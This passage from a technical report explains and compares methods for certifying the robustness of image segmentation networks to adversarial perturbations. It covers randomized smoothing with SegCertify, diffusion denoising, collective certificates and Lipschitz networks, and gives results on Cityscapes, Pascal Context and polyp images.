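4. Compare the p-values with a level strict enough to cover all N tests at once.
5. Label the pixels that pass with their guess and abstain on the others.

The same noisy copies are used for every pixel, so an image needs 110 runs of the network in total, not 110 per pixel. The first batch has to be separate from the second because choosing a class and testing it on the same copies would overstate the evidence for that class. Similarly, someone who tosses a coin ten times and then picks the side that came up more often will too easily find "evidence" that the coin is biased.

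For σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, the radius σΦ⁻¹(τ) is 0.25 × 0.674 = 0.17. Raising τ to 0.95 increases Φ⁻¹(τ) to 1.645 and the radius to 0.41. A higher threshold thus gives a larger radius without more noise, but certifying a pixel at that threshold takes more samples.

### How many votes a pixel needs

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest way to cover all the tests, compares every p-value with α/N. For a Cityscapes image and α = 0.001 this level is

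$$\frac{0.001}{2{,}097{,}152} \approx 4.8 \times 10^{-10}.$$

With τ = 0.75 and n = 100, a pixel needs 98 votes to be certified, although the threshold is only 75%. A pixel whose true share is exactly 75% gets 98 or more votes with probability 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is below the significance level, and 97 or more with probability 2.1 × 10⁻⁹, which is above it.

This makes the algorithm much more cautious than its threshold suggests. A pixel with a true share of 90% should get a label, but it receives 98 votes only about once in 500 attempts, so the algorithm almost always abstains. This pixel would need about 270 copies to have an even chance of getting its label. Most of the pixels that pass at 100 copies have a true share near or above 98%, which would justify a radius of about 0.5. They get 0.17 because the algorithm proves only that the share exceeds 75%.

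| Threshold τ | Noisy copies | Votes needed at the strictest level | Radius at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 100 | 98 | 0.17 |
| 0.90 | 300 | 297 | 0.32 |
| 0.95 | 500 | 499 | 0.41 |

With τ = 0.95, even a unanimous vote can be too weak to certify a pixel. A pixel with a true share of 95% wins all n votes with probability 0.95ⁿ, which falls below the required 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ only from n = 419. With fewer copies, the algorithm abstains on every pixel, however stable the network is. When Fischer and colleagues raised τ with 300 copies, certified accuracy fell slowly up to τ = 0.92 and then collapsed. The same calculation puts the limit for 300 copies at τ = 0.93.

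The Holm correction is less strict than Bonferroni and gives the same confidence. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with α/N, the second with α/(N − 1) and so on, until one fails. On a street image where at least 78% of the pixels have 98 votes or more, the level rises enough after those pixels pass to let pixels with 97 votes pass too. Holm does not help below 419 copies at τ = 0.95, because the smallest p-value must still pass at α/N. On real images the choice mattered little, since few pixels were near the limit. Bonferroni usually added 0.3 percentage points of abstentions or less. The largest increase was 1.7 points, in a configuration that combined the network's outputs at several image sizes. Holm took 0.1 seconds per image, so there is no reason not to use it.

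Tolerating a few false certificates has a larger effect. A simple rule multiplies the level by the number of tolerated errors plus one. If an application accepts false certificates for up to 1% of the pixels in an image, the level becomes 10⁻⁵ whatever the image size, and at τ = 0.75 a pixel needs 93 votes rather than 98. In simulations with a million pixels, Fischer and colleagues found a large gain from tolerating one error. A tolerance of 1% is harder to defend in a street scene, where 1% of the image is about 21,000 pixels, enough to cover a pedestrian.

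### What the confidence covers

With α = 0.001, the probability is at least 99.9% that every labelled pixel in the image has a true vote share above τ. This probability is over the random noise, not over the images or attacks. If the statement is true for an image, the guarantee covers every perturbation within the radius at once.

The 99.9% applies to each image separately. Over 100 test images, the chance that at least one contains a false certificate can be as high as 10%. Getting 99.9% for the whole test set would require dividing α by another 100, and a pixel would then need all 100 votes at τ = 0.75. A rare false certificate on a few pixels barely changes an average score, but it matters more for a camera that delivers thousands of images an hour.

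The guarantee also applies to an ideal smoothed model whose vote shares are known exactly. A deployed system must sample again when it receives the attacked image. This second run has its own 0.1% chance of error and may abstain where the first run gave a label. If both runs label a pixel, the labels agree with at least 99.8% probability. This bound requires fresh noise that the attacker cannot predict, because an attacker who knew the noise patterns in advance could design a perturbation against the 110 noisy copies, and the test would no longer be valid.

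The confidence level does not limit how often the algorithm abstains needlessly. An algorithm that abstained on every pixel would satisfy the guarantee, so certified accuracy is informative only when reported with the abstention rate.

### Results on street scenes and everyday photographs

Fischer and colleagues tested SegCertify on 100 images each from Cityscapes and Pascal Context. The base model was HRNetV2, a common segmentation network, trained with noise of σ = 0.25. The network can also run on a reduced copy of the image and enlarge its output, and the certificates still cover every pixel at the original size. Each cell in the table gives the Cityscapes result first, then the Pascal Context result. The smoothed models all use σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, and abstentions count as errors in the accuracy.

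| Model and input size | Radius | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | Abstentions | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, full size | none | 0.97 / 0.77 | 0.81 / 0.42 | 0 / 0 | 0.5 / 0.2 |
| Noise-trained base model, full size | none | 0.91 / 0.53 | 0.57 / 0.18 | 0 / 0 | 0.5 / 0.2 |
| Smoothed, full size, 100 copies | 0.17 | 0.88 / 0.55 | 0.59 / 0.22 | 11% / 22% | 93 / 19 |
| Smoothed, half size, 100 copies | 0.17 | 0.88 / 0.48 | 0.54 / 0.16 | 6% / 9% | 76 / 16 |
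| Smoothed, half size, 300 copies | 0.32 | 0.87 / 0.46 | 0.53 / 0.15 | 8% / 17% | 143 / 27 |
| Smoothed, half size, 500 copies | 0.41 | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.52 / 0.19 | 9% / 21% | 229 / 38 |

Most of the accuracy loss comes from training with noise rather than from certification. On Cityscapes, training with noise lowers accuracy by six points, and certification lowers it by three more. On Pascal Context, which has 59 classes and more varied scenes, training with noise lowers accuracy by 24 points, and certification lowers it no further. At full image size, the certified mIoU is higher than the noise-trained network's on both datasets. Abstaining where that network was wrong raises the mIoU because a wrong label counts against two classes, as a false pixel for one and a missing pixel for the other, while an abstention counts only as a missing pixel.

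Raising the radius from 0.17 to 0.41 at half size lowers accuracy by only two or three points on either dataset, but takes longer because the network must process five times as many copies. Adding more noise also enlarges the radius but reduces accuracy much more. With σ = 0.5 at full size, twice the training noise level, accuracy on Cityscapes falls from 88% to 34% and mIoU falls to 0.06.

On half-size images, however, the same network with σ = 0.5 keeps an accuracy of 86% at a radius of 0.34. Fischer and colleagues explain that shrinking the image reduces the noise. If each new pixel is the average of four old ones, the noise falls by half, to the level used in training. With σ = 0.5, τ = 0.95 and 500 copies, the network certifies 82% of the pixels in half-size images at a radius of 0.82 and abstains on 16%. This is their best result at a large radius, and it required no new training.

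The method abstains mainly on pixels where classes meet, because the predicted edge moves slightly from one noisy copy to the next. It also abstains where the base model is wrong and on objects that the benchmark does not score, such as the bonnet of the camera car. The abstention rate and the accuracy may therefore cover different sets of pixels, so adding them would be misleading.

Anani and colleagues reused the same trained network and found that SegCertify abstained on 21% of the pixels in ACDC, a dataset of street scenes in snow, rain, fog and darkness, compared with 7% on Cityscapes. Bad weather makes the base model less confident, so a guarantee measured in good weather is a poor guide to how much of the road a car could rely on in fog. The abstention rate on Cityscapes was also 21% when averaged over classes rather than pixels, because SegCertify abstains more often on rare classes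 than on large, easy ones such as road.

With the same network, σ, τ and number of copies, Anani and colleagues report a certified mIoU of 0.37 on Cityscapes, while Fischer and colleagues report 0.59. Their test images differ, but the 22-point gap is probably due more to how each group averages over classes that do not appear in an image.

The method's other main weakness is its running time. On one consumer graphics card from 2018, an image that takes half a second without smoothing takes 93 seconds with it. About 30 of those seconds are spent computing p-values, which looks avoidable. With 100 copies, a pixel can have only 101 possible vote counts, so a table of 101 p-values would cover all two million pixels. The other 60 seconds are mostly spent running the network, and reducing that time requires fewer copies or faster hardware.

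### Removing the noise with a diffusion model

Laousy and colleagues avoid training with noise by cleaning each noisy copy before the segmentation network receives it. Their denoiser is a diffusion model, a generative network that learns to turn noise into images by removing a little noise at a time. During its training, the model receives images of the form

$$\sqrt{\beta_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,\eta,$$

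where η is standard Gaussian noise and t is a time step that sets the mixture. Smoothing produces x + ση instead. If one multiplies this by √β_t and picks the step at which (1 − β_t)/β_t = σ², the noise has exactly the strength that the denoiser expects. For σ = 0.5, this means β_t = 0.8. The denoiser then estimates the clean image, and the segmentation network labels the estimate.

Adding a denoiser before the segmentation network requires no new proof of the certificate, because the theorem holds for any base model, including the two combined. If the denoiser erases a pedestrian, the votes at those pixels go to the wrong class or split, which lowers the certified accuracy but does not invalidate the guarantee.

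A diffusion model normally removes noise in many small steps, but a single large step worked better here. On Cityscapes with σ = 1.0, certified accuracy was 47% with one step and 29% with many. Over many steps, the model starts to generate false content. In one example, a flower pot and a person reading vanished and the furniture changed shape. The single step also takes far less computation, because the full process at this noise level runs the denoiser 258 times for each noisy copy.

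The main experiments combine a denoiser of 552 million parameters with a large vision transformer trained only on clean images. Laousy and colleagues report an average gain of 21 points of accuracy over SegCertify across three noise levels on each of the two datasets. Individual results range from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 41. The average also covers only comparisons with SegCertify at full size, where the older network's accuracy had collapsed when the noise doubled. The table adds Fischer and colleagues' own results for SegCertify at half size. Again, the first number is certified accuracy on Cityscapes and the second is on Pascal Context.

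| Method (τ = 0.75, 100 copies) | Radius 0.17 | Radius 0.34 |
|---|---|---|
| SegCertify, full size | 0.88 / 0.55 | 0.34 / 0.17 |
| SegCertify, half size | 0.88 / 0.48 | 0.86 / 0.36 |
| Denoiser and noise-trained HRNet, full size | 0.70 / 0.47 | 0.55 / 0.42 |
| Denoiser and transformer, full size | 0.77 / 0.67 | 0.65 / 0.54 |

On Cityscapes, the older method at half size beats the denoiser at both radii, by 11 and 21 points. On Pascal Context, the denoiser with the transformer is clearly better. Much of this advantage comes from the transformer, which is also more accurate on clean images (85% against 77%). With an ordinary HRNet instead, the denoiser reached 56% at a radius of 0.17, about the same as SegCertify with noise-trained weights.

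Resolution probably explains the difference between the datasets. The denoiser accepts only images of 256 × 256 pixels, so a Cityscapes image must be shrunk to 3% of its pixels and enlarged again before it reaches the segmentation network. Pascal Context images are 480 × 480 and lose much less. In line with this, the certified accuracy of the ordinary HRNet on Cityscapes rose from 58% to 78% when it also worked on a quarter-size image. A denoiser for large images might therefore change the result on Cityscapes. Anyone with a good segmentation model can already get a non-trivial certificate without retraining it, though this takes 131 seconds per image instead of 93.

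### Coarser labels in place of abstention

The coarser labels of Anani and colleagues can make it possible to certify a pixel on which SegCertify abstains, without changing the noise or the base model. Suppose a pixel gets 100 votes, with 60 for car, 38 for truck and two for building. SegCertify abstains because 60 votes are too few to establish a share above 75%. If car and truck both count as "vehicle", the pixel has 98 votes for that label, exactly the number needed to certify it on a Cityscapes image.

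The method, AdaptiveCertify, requires a tree of classes. On Cityscapes, for example, bus belongs to vehicle and vehicle belongs to dynamic obstacle. From the first batch of noisy copies, the algorithm computes the network's average probability for each class at a pixel and takes the difference between the top two. If the difference is small, the pixel gets a coarser level of the tree. In the test, each vote then counts for the parent class at that level. A parent receives all the votes of its children, so the new test never has fewer votes than the old one, and the abstention rate cannot rise.

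On 200 images per dataset, with σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, abstentions fell from 7% to 5% on Cityscapes, from 21% to 16% on ACDC and from 20% to 16% on Pascal Context. The score that discounts coarse labels rose by only one point on each dataset, because few pixels gain a label and those that do get only partial credit. The effect is larger when the base model performs poorly. With σ = 0.5 on Cityscapes, abstentions fell from 26% to 15% and the score rose from 0.41 to 0.44.

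These scores are slightly biased because Anani and colleagues chose the thresholds for the levels by searching for the best score on the first 100 test images, which make up half of the images in the reported results. This does not affect the guarantee for each image.

The tree determines how useful the coarser labels are. Building and person are one of the most commonly confused pairs of classes on Cityscapes, and the tree groups both under "obstacle". A car must avoid hitting either, but this label doesn't distinguish a person, who may step into the road, from a building.

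### Cheaper smoothing since 2025

Most attempts to speed up smoothing have focused on classifiers that assign one label per image. The largest speedups come from replacing the noisy runs with an approximation.

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, run the network once and estimate how noise would spread through it by treating its inner layers as linear near the image. This gives an approximate distribution over the class probabilities. They draw 100,000 samples from it, which takes far less computation than running the network 100,000 times, and put the resulting vote share into the usual radius formula. The time per image fell from 9.8 to 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images, and from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. One network ran 494 times faster on a Raspberry Pi,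 a small hobby computer.

The confidence statement here applies to the approximation. Lin and colleagues prove that the approximation is close to their model of the network's output when the noise causes little variation in that output, but the bound contains an unknown constant and they do not subtract the error from the radius. Their results suggest that the error is large. For networks trained without noise on CIFAR-10, direct sampling with σ = 0.5 certified the correct class for 8.4% of the images at radius zero, while the fast method certified 85.4%. If both results describe the same network, as the setup implies, the smoothed classifier cannot give the correct class a majority on 85% of the images, and most of the fast certificates would hold only for the approximation.

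*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) is more explicit about what it gives up. Its proxy replaces the sampling with a single run of the network, after a one-time calibration that uses 20,000 noisy copies per image. The guarantee becomes marginal, meaning it limits the average error rate over inputs but no longer holds for each input. The paper tests the proxy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

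Other work tightens the certificates obtained from a given number of samples or adapts the noise to each input. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) derives a new radius and tighter confidence intervals. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second smoothed model to choose the noise level σ for each image and certifies that choice as well. This improves accuracy at most radii on CIFAR-10 but makes inference about 60% slower, and the experiments cover only classifiers.

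Segmentation makes several of these shortcuts harder to use. Giving easy inputs fewer samples saves a lot of computation on separate images, but all the pixels of one image share the same noisy copies, so the difficult pixels determine how many samples the whole image needs. Lin and colleagues' approximation requires the response of the final features to each input value. For a label map, it would require this at every pixel, for 6.3 million input values. A marginal guarantee would have to specify whether it averages over pixels or over images, because an average over pixels could hide errors that all fall on the same small object.

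Progress on segmentation has been slower. Hashemi and colleagues list only three papers that apply smoothing to the task, one each by Fischer and colleagues, Hao and colleagues (2022), and Anani and colleagues. Hashemi and colleagues' own method is faster, but it covers perturbations drawn at random, not the worst one. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies SegCertify's thresholded vote to maps of the pixels that influenced a classifier's decision. Collective certificates also build on smoothing, some with noise that varies over the image, but they need more samples. Massena and colleagues consider smoothing unusable in systems that need predictions within a second, and they report that their own sampling-free certificates are about 600 times faster.

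## Certifying how many pixels one perturbation can change

SegCertify certifies each pixel separately and reports how many it certifies. The resulting score is valid but often too low, because the method assumes the attacker can choose a different perturbation for each pixel. A real attacker perturbs the image only once, and a collective certificate uses this to prove that more labels stay unchanged.

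### What separate counting gives away

Let $y_n$ be the label of pixel n on the original image, $f_n(x')$ its label on a perturbed image x′, and B the set of images within the budget. The expression I[·] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For each pixel, a certificate provides a set $H_n$ of images on which the pixel provably keeps its label. Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, relate the true count to the provable ones:

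$$\min_{x'\in B}\sum_n I[f_n(x')=y_n]\ \ge\ \min_{x'\in B}\sum_n I[x'\in H_n]\ \ge\ \sum_n \min_{x'\in B} I[x'\in H_n].$$

The left-hand side is the number of labels that survive the worst perturbation. The middle expression counts a pixel only if its proof covers the perturbed image. This can only lower the number, since a label may survive without a proof. The right-hand side moves the minimum inside the sum, which lets the attacker pick a different image for each pixel. The number can fall again, because a real attacker must use one image for all pixels. SegCertify computes the right-hand side.

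The middle and the right-hand side are equal when every $H_n$ is a ball around the same image, in the same norm. Suppose six pixels have a certified radius of 0.1, four have a radius of 0.3, and the budget is 0.2. Every perturbation of size 0.2 lies outside the six small balls and inside the four large ones, so both counts are four. The true number of pixels that keep their labels may be higher, because a pixel's label can stay the same outside its ball, but the balls alone are not enough to prove it.

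Ordinary smoothing produces such balls because the noise has the same strength everywhere. A better count needs more information than one radius per pixel, such as which parts of the image each label depends on or a limit on how far all the outputs can move together.

### Noise that depends on the region

*Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023; first appeared in 2021) introduced the first collective certificate, for graph neural networks. These models label the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations, using the data on each node and its neighbours. The certificate uses the parts of the input that each label depends on. If a label depends only on a small neighbourhood, changes elsewhere cannot affect it, so an attacker must spread a limited number of changes over the graph to alter many labels. On Citeseer, a citation dataset, the average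 number of certifiable changes to the node data rose from 7 to 351.

Most segmentation networks have no such strict limit, because every input pixel has some influence on every label. The graph certificate then gives the same number as separate counting. Localized randomized smoothing relies on the weaker assumption that a label depends mostly on nearby pixels. It divides the image into a grid and labels each cell separately. For each cell, it makes many copies of the image with weak noise inside the cell and stronger noise further away, runs the network on them and keeps only the votes inside the cell. It then combines the labels from all cells.

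The standard deviation grows with the distance between cells:

$$\sigma = \sigma_{\min} + (\sigma_{\max}-\sigma_{\min})\,\frac{d}{W},$$

where d is the number of rows or columns between the two cells, whichever is larger, and W is the number of columns. With five columns, σ_min = 0.15 and σ_max = 1.0, the noise is 0.15 in the cell itself, 0.32 in the next one and 0.83 four columns away.

A pixel whose winning class has a vote share of at least q keeps its label on every perturbed image for which

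$$\sum_d \frac{(x'_d-x_d)^2}{\sigma_d^2} < \big(\Phi^{-1}(q)\big)^2,$$

where d now runs over the input values. If all the $\sigma_d$ are equal, this is the familiar ball of radius σΦ⁻¹(q). Otherwise it is an ellipsoid, narrow for changes near the pixel, where the noise is weak, and wide for changes far away. Pixels in different cells have ellipsoids that are narrow in different directions, so the attacker cannot leave all of them cheaply.

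Suppose an image consists of two equally large cells, A and B. The noise has standard deviation 0.15 in the cell that the network is labelling and 0.32 in the other, and every pixel has a vote share of 90%. An attacker who changes only cell A can break the proofs for its pixels with a perturbation of size 0.15 × 1.28 = 0.19, and the same is true for B. Certifying each pixel separately therefore certifies none at a budget of 0.20. A single perturbation must have size at least 0.246 to break the proofs in both cells, so at a budget of 0.20 at least half of the labels are guaranteed not to change.

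### The attacker's budget as an optimization problem

For a real image, a solver has to find the most damaging way to spend the budget. Schuchardt and colleagues write this as

$$\min_{b,\,t}\ \sum_n t_n \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_d w^{(n)}_d\, b_d \ \ge\ (1-t_n)\,\eta^{(n)}, \qquad \sum_d b_d \le \epsilon^2.$$

Here $b_d \ge 0$ is the squared change to input value d, $w^{(n)}_d = 1/\sigma_d^2$ is its weight for pixel n, and $\eta^{(n)}$ is the squared Φ⁻¹(q) of that pixel. The variable $t_n$ is 1 if the proof for pixel n holds and 0 if the attacker breaks it. The constraint allows $t_n = 0$ only if the weighted changes add up to at least $\eta^{(n)}$. The minimum is the certified number of unchanged labels. To certify accuracy instead of stability, one sums only over the correctly labelled pixels.

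For a Cityscapes image at half size, this program would have about 2.1 million variables. To reduce that number, the method uses a single budget variable for all input values in a cell, since they have the same noise. It also rounds each η down to one of a fixed number of levels, which makes the proof slightly weaker but keeps it valid. With 24 cells and 2,048 levels, about 49,000 variables remain.

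The yes-or-no variables $t_n$ still make the program slow to solve exactly, so Schuchardt and colleagues let them take any value between 0 and 1. This linear relaxation gives the attacker more options, so its minimum is never above the exact one and is still a valid certificate. But the certificate can be weaker, because the attacker can now partly break a proof. In the example with two cells, the relaxed program certifies only 34% of the pixels at a budget of 0.20, compared with 50% for the exact one. To limit the loss, the method first counts in full every pixel whose proof would hold even if the whole budget went to its most sensitive cell, then runs the program on the rest. All the published results use the relaxed version.

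Localized smoothing may not improve on ordinary smoothing. In the same example, uniform noise of σ = 0.2 with a vote share of 90% would give every pixel a radius of 0.256 and certify the whole image at a budget of 0.20. Localized smoothing helps only if weak noise near a pixel keeps the labels much more accurate than uniform noise would.

### Localized smoothing on photographs and street scenes

Schuchardt and colleagues tested this on 100 half-size photographs from PASCAL VOC with a U-Net, a convolutional segmentation network. Their baseline was a stronger version of SegCertify that gives every pixel its own radius. They reported each model's mIoU and average certifiable radius, which is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against budget. All certificates hold with 99% confidence, and abstentions count as errors.

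With noise levels σ between 0.15 and 1.0, separate counting certified nothing beyond a budget of 0.45. Using the same votes, the collective program counted pixels jointly and raised that limit to 1.15. The limit for separate counting comes from the weakest noise. With 10,240 copies and a correction for 41,500 pixels, even a unanimous vote proves a radius of at most about 2.97σ, which is 0.45 for σ = 0.15.

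Whether localized smoothing outperforms SegCertify depends on how many copies SegCertify receives. The grid had 15 cells, so 10,240 copies per cell required 153,600 runs of the network per image. When SegCertify received only 10,240 copies, localized smoothing was better for all models with an mIoU above 35.3%. For example, uniform noise of 0.1 gave an mIoU of 46.3% and an average radius of 0.24, while localized noise between 0.09 and 0.2 gave an mIoU 6.1 points higher and a radius of 0.25. When SegCertify also received 153,600 copies, localized smoothing was better only for models with an mIoU between 52.4% and 57.8% or above 60.8%. With that many copies, a unanimous vote is enough to certify a radius of about 3.72σ instead of 2.97σ, but localized smoothing loses this gain because it splits its copies among the cells.

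The method did worse on Cityscapes. Schuchardt and colleagues used DeepLabV3, which gathers context from a wide area, with a grid of 24 cells and 50 validation images. With the same total number of copies, localized smoothing beat SegCertify only for models with an mIoU below 0.11. Even with 24 times as many copies as SegCertify, it was better only below an mIoU of 0.21, a level at which a segmentation is hardly usable. The researchers offer three possible reasons, which their experiments do not separate: they trained the networks only on uniform noise, distance in the grid may be a poor measure of how much a region matters to a label, and DeepLabV3 may be less local than a U-Net.

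The certificates are also slow to compute. On an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor, processing 153,600 copies of an image took 70 seconds for the U-Net and 1,204 seconds (20 minutes) for DeepLabV3. At DeepLabV3's speed, the test with 24 times as many copies would take about eight hours per image. Solving the linear program added less than three seconds per budget, so sampling took almost all of the time.

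With a single grid cell, the method reduces to SegCertify, so tuning the grid never has to give a worse result. For segmentation, though, there is little evidence so far that using more than one cell helps. The idea works better on graphs, where labels do depend mostly on close neighbours.

### Limiting how far all outputs can move

The other way to a joint count does without noise. A function has Lipschitz constant L if a change of size ε in its input never changes its output by more than Lε. For a classifier with a known L, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on such networks, give the certified l2 radius as

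$$R = \frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt{2}\,L},$$

where the margin is the difference between the two largest logits. In the example from the start of the report, the logits at one pixel were 4.1 for road and 3.8 for pavement. The cheapest way to change the label lowers the road score by 0.15 and raises the pavement score by 0.15, which is an output change with an l2 norm of 0.212. If L = 1, the attacker must change the image by at least 0.212.

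The exact Lipschitz constant of an ordinary convolutional network is unknown, and the easily computed upper bounds are so large that the certified radii are too small to be useful. A large margin does not by itself make a classifier robust. Brau and colleagues show an image on which an ordinary classifier has a margin of 10.2, yet a perturbation of size about 0.07 is enough to eliminate it. On the same image, a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a certified radius of 0.24.

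Designers therefore build the limit into the network. They restrict the weights of each linear layer so that it never lengthens a vector. The usual activation functions do not increase distances either, so a chain of such layers has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Massena and colleagues built a version of DeepLabV3 this way. They divided each sum of N branches by N and each concatenation of N branches by √N. They also replaced batch normalization, which rescales the features, with a step that only centres them. They avoided attention, the central operation of transformers, because standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

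One run of such a network gives the label and margin of every pixel, and hence a radius for each. Unlike smoothing, it also bounds the total change across all pixels, because the Lipschitz constant applies to the whole output, with the logits at all pixels taken as one vector. If the image changes by ε, the squared changes to these logits add up to at most L²ε², so a large change at some pixels leaves less for the others.

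### Sorting the pixels by cost

Changing the label of a pixel with radius R uses at least R² of the squared budget ε². One perturbation can therefore change a group of labels only if their squared radii sum to at most ε². In the worst case, the attacker changes the pixels with the smallest radii first. *Fast Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, a set of slides by Massena (2026), presents this as a knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable items under a weight limit. Every pixel has the same value here, so sorting by radius solves the problem exactly, although knapsack problems can be hard in general.

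Suppose five pixels have radii of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and the budget is 0.15. Considering each pixel separately certifies only the last one. The table lists the running sum of the squared radii, starting with the smallest.

| Labels changed | Sum of squared radii | Smallest budget that might suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.141 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.173 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.200 |
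| 5 | 0.13 | 0.361 |

The squared budget of 0.0225 allows at most two label changes, so at least three of the five labels stay the same, although four of the pixels are individually vulnerable. The last column also shows how large a budget is needed to change a given number of labels. Changing three takes a budget of at least 0.173.

The joint bound's advantage over separate counting grows with image size. If every pixel of a 1024 by 1024 image had a radius of 0.001, separate counting would certify no pixels at a budget of 0.1. Under the joint bound, at most (0.1/0.001)² = 10,000 labels could change, so at least 99% of the pixels would keep their labels.

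Joint counting gives a gain in the example because the network's outputs share one Lipschitz limit. The radii alone, which describe balls around a single image, would give no gain. Under the shared limit, four pixels that respond equally to the same change can each respond at most half as strongly as a single pixel could. Sorting is invalid for radii from randomized smoothing. As Brau and colleagues explain, smoothing also imposes a Lipschitz bound, with a constant of 1/σ on a transformed vote share, but it does so for each score separately. These separate bounds don't rule out one perturbation of size 0.1 changing all four of the weaker labels at once.

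### Why the joint bound is still pessimistic

The bound of three surviving labels assumes that the attacker can produce any output change with a norm of up to Lε. But the attacker controls only the image, and many of these output changes may not correspond to any image. The assumed attack changes the top two logits at two chosen pixels by exactly the amounts needed to flip their labels and leaves every other logit alone. A real perturbation also changes logits at pixels whose labels stay the same, which uses up part of the norm limit without flipping any labels. If the change that flips the first pixel also strengthens the label of the second, four labels survive instead of three.

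The constant L is a worst case over all images and all directions, and the network may respond much less at a particular image. Massena and colleagues say that an attack may not be able to produce the worst label maps they compute. They suggest tightening the bound with information about which input pixels each label depends on, which localized smoothing also tries to use.

The sorting method can be extended to scores other than pixel accuracy. The IoU of a class falls when its correct pixels get other labels and when other pixels get its label. For every possible split of the budget between these two kinds of error, Massena and colleagues take the pixels of each kind that need the smallest perturbation to change, then keep the split with the lowest IoU. For the class "person" on Cityscapes, the certified IoU is 31.76% at a budget of 0.01, 11.43% at 0.05 and 3.83% at 0.1.

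### Speed and accuracy on Cityscapes

Massena and colleagues compared their network with SegCertify on Cityscapes images of 1024 by 1024 pixels. They counted abstentions as errors, so for both methods the certified figure is a lower bound on pixel accuracy under the worst attack. For SegCertify, they kept the best of several noise levels, and the certificates have 99.9% confidence.

| Budget (l2) | Method | Certified pixel accuracy | Runs of the network | Time per image |
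|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lipschitz network | 81.80% | 1 | about 0.1 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 53.48% | 60 | 59.8 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 83.13% | 80 | 62.1 s |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz network | 77.34% | 1 | about 0.1 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 38.91% | 60 | 60.3 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 84.84% | 120 | 63.3 s |

SegCertify scores higher at the larger budget than at the smaller one only because it had 120 copies there instead of 80.

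At a budget of 0.1, the two methods are within 1.3 points of each other. This does not show that the proofs are equally tight, because they apply to different networks. SegCertify ran on an unconstrained DeepLabV3 trained with noise, while the Lipschitz certificates are for the constrained version. The Lipschitz results also cover the whole test set, while the SegCertify results are averages of five runs on 100 images, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.7 points. At 0.17, SegCertify leads by 7.5 points, which is probably too much for the difference in images to explain.

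The speed advantage of about 600 times holds for the code that Massena and colleagues ran, but much of it could be removed. Doubling the number of copies from 60 to 120 added only three seconds. Running the network on 80 copies therefore seems to take about four seconds, and most of the other 58 seconds probably go into computing p-values, which a small lookup table could supply in almost no time. The Lipschitz network would then be about 40 times faster, which would still be decisive for a camera that needs several certified images per second.

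Another argument for the Lipschitz approach is that its guarantee does not depend on chance. *LipNeXt* (2026), a paper on Lipschitz image classifiers, calls even an error rate below 0.1% unsuitable where certificates must be absolute. But the theorem assumes exact arithmetic, and computers round. Brau and colleagues describe how researchers found exploitable flaws in a published certifier for Lipschitz classifiers. In one demonstration, it reported that 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits were certifiably robust, although attacks within the budget succeeded on more images than this allows. A common way of estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant also approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and every certified radius too large.

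### The polyp case

Massena and colleagues trained their polyp network on Kvasir-SEG, endoscopy images in which doctors have marked polyps. To certify its false negative rate, or miss rate, they use the same method, except that the attacker applies the whole budget to polyp pixels. The table gives the certified miss rate at a fixed budget and the budget needed to reach a fixed miss rate.

| Budget (l2) | Certified limit on the miss rate | Miss rate the attacker wants | Budget required, average over images |
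|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61.2% | 70% | at least 0.423 |
| 0.2 | 76.8% | 85% | at least 0.563 |
| 0.3 | 87.1% | 95% | at least 0.675 |

At a budget of 0.1, the network provably still finds at least 38.8% of the polyp pixels, though the certificate does not limit false alarms. Finding that share may be enough to draw a surgeon's attention to the right place, but not to outline the polyp.

Individual images can have much stronger guarantees than the average. On one image, a smaller network missed 1% of the polyp pixels without an attack, and the certificate limits the miss rate to about 14% at a budget of 0.25. Polyp size is a likely reason, since with equal radii, hiding the same share of a polyp with four times as many pixels requires twice the budget. Small polyps, which are probably the easiest to overlook, thus tend to have the weakest guarantees. Reporting the results by polyp size would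 be more informative than reporting the average.

The network takes about 0.05 seconds per image, so it could run during a procedure and certify the stability of its predictions on live images.

### What the constraint costs

Massena and colleagues trained the same DeepLabV3 design on Cityscapes with and without the Lipschitz constraint, aiming only for accuracy. The constraint lowered pixel accuracy from 94.41% to 92.07% and mIoU from 64.55% to 51.80%. The much larger drop in mIoU suggests that most of the loss is in the rarer classes. Both measures fell further when Fischer and colleagues trained with noise, though they used a different network and larger images.

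The constraint alone has these drawbacks, and the constrained network was still too brittle to certify. A network with L = 1 can have large radii only if its margins are large, so the training objective has to reward large margins. This is usually done by rescaling the logits before the softmax. If the scale is small, the loss stays high until the network separates the classes widely, which makes it more robust but less accurate. If the scale is large, tiny margins are enough. Researchers call this setting a temperature, but they don't always mean the same thing by it. Brau and colleagues divide the logits by the temperature, so a higher value favours large radii, whereas Massena and colleagues associate a high temperature with accuracy. It is therefore worth checking the convention before using one paper's value in another paper's code.

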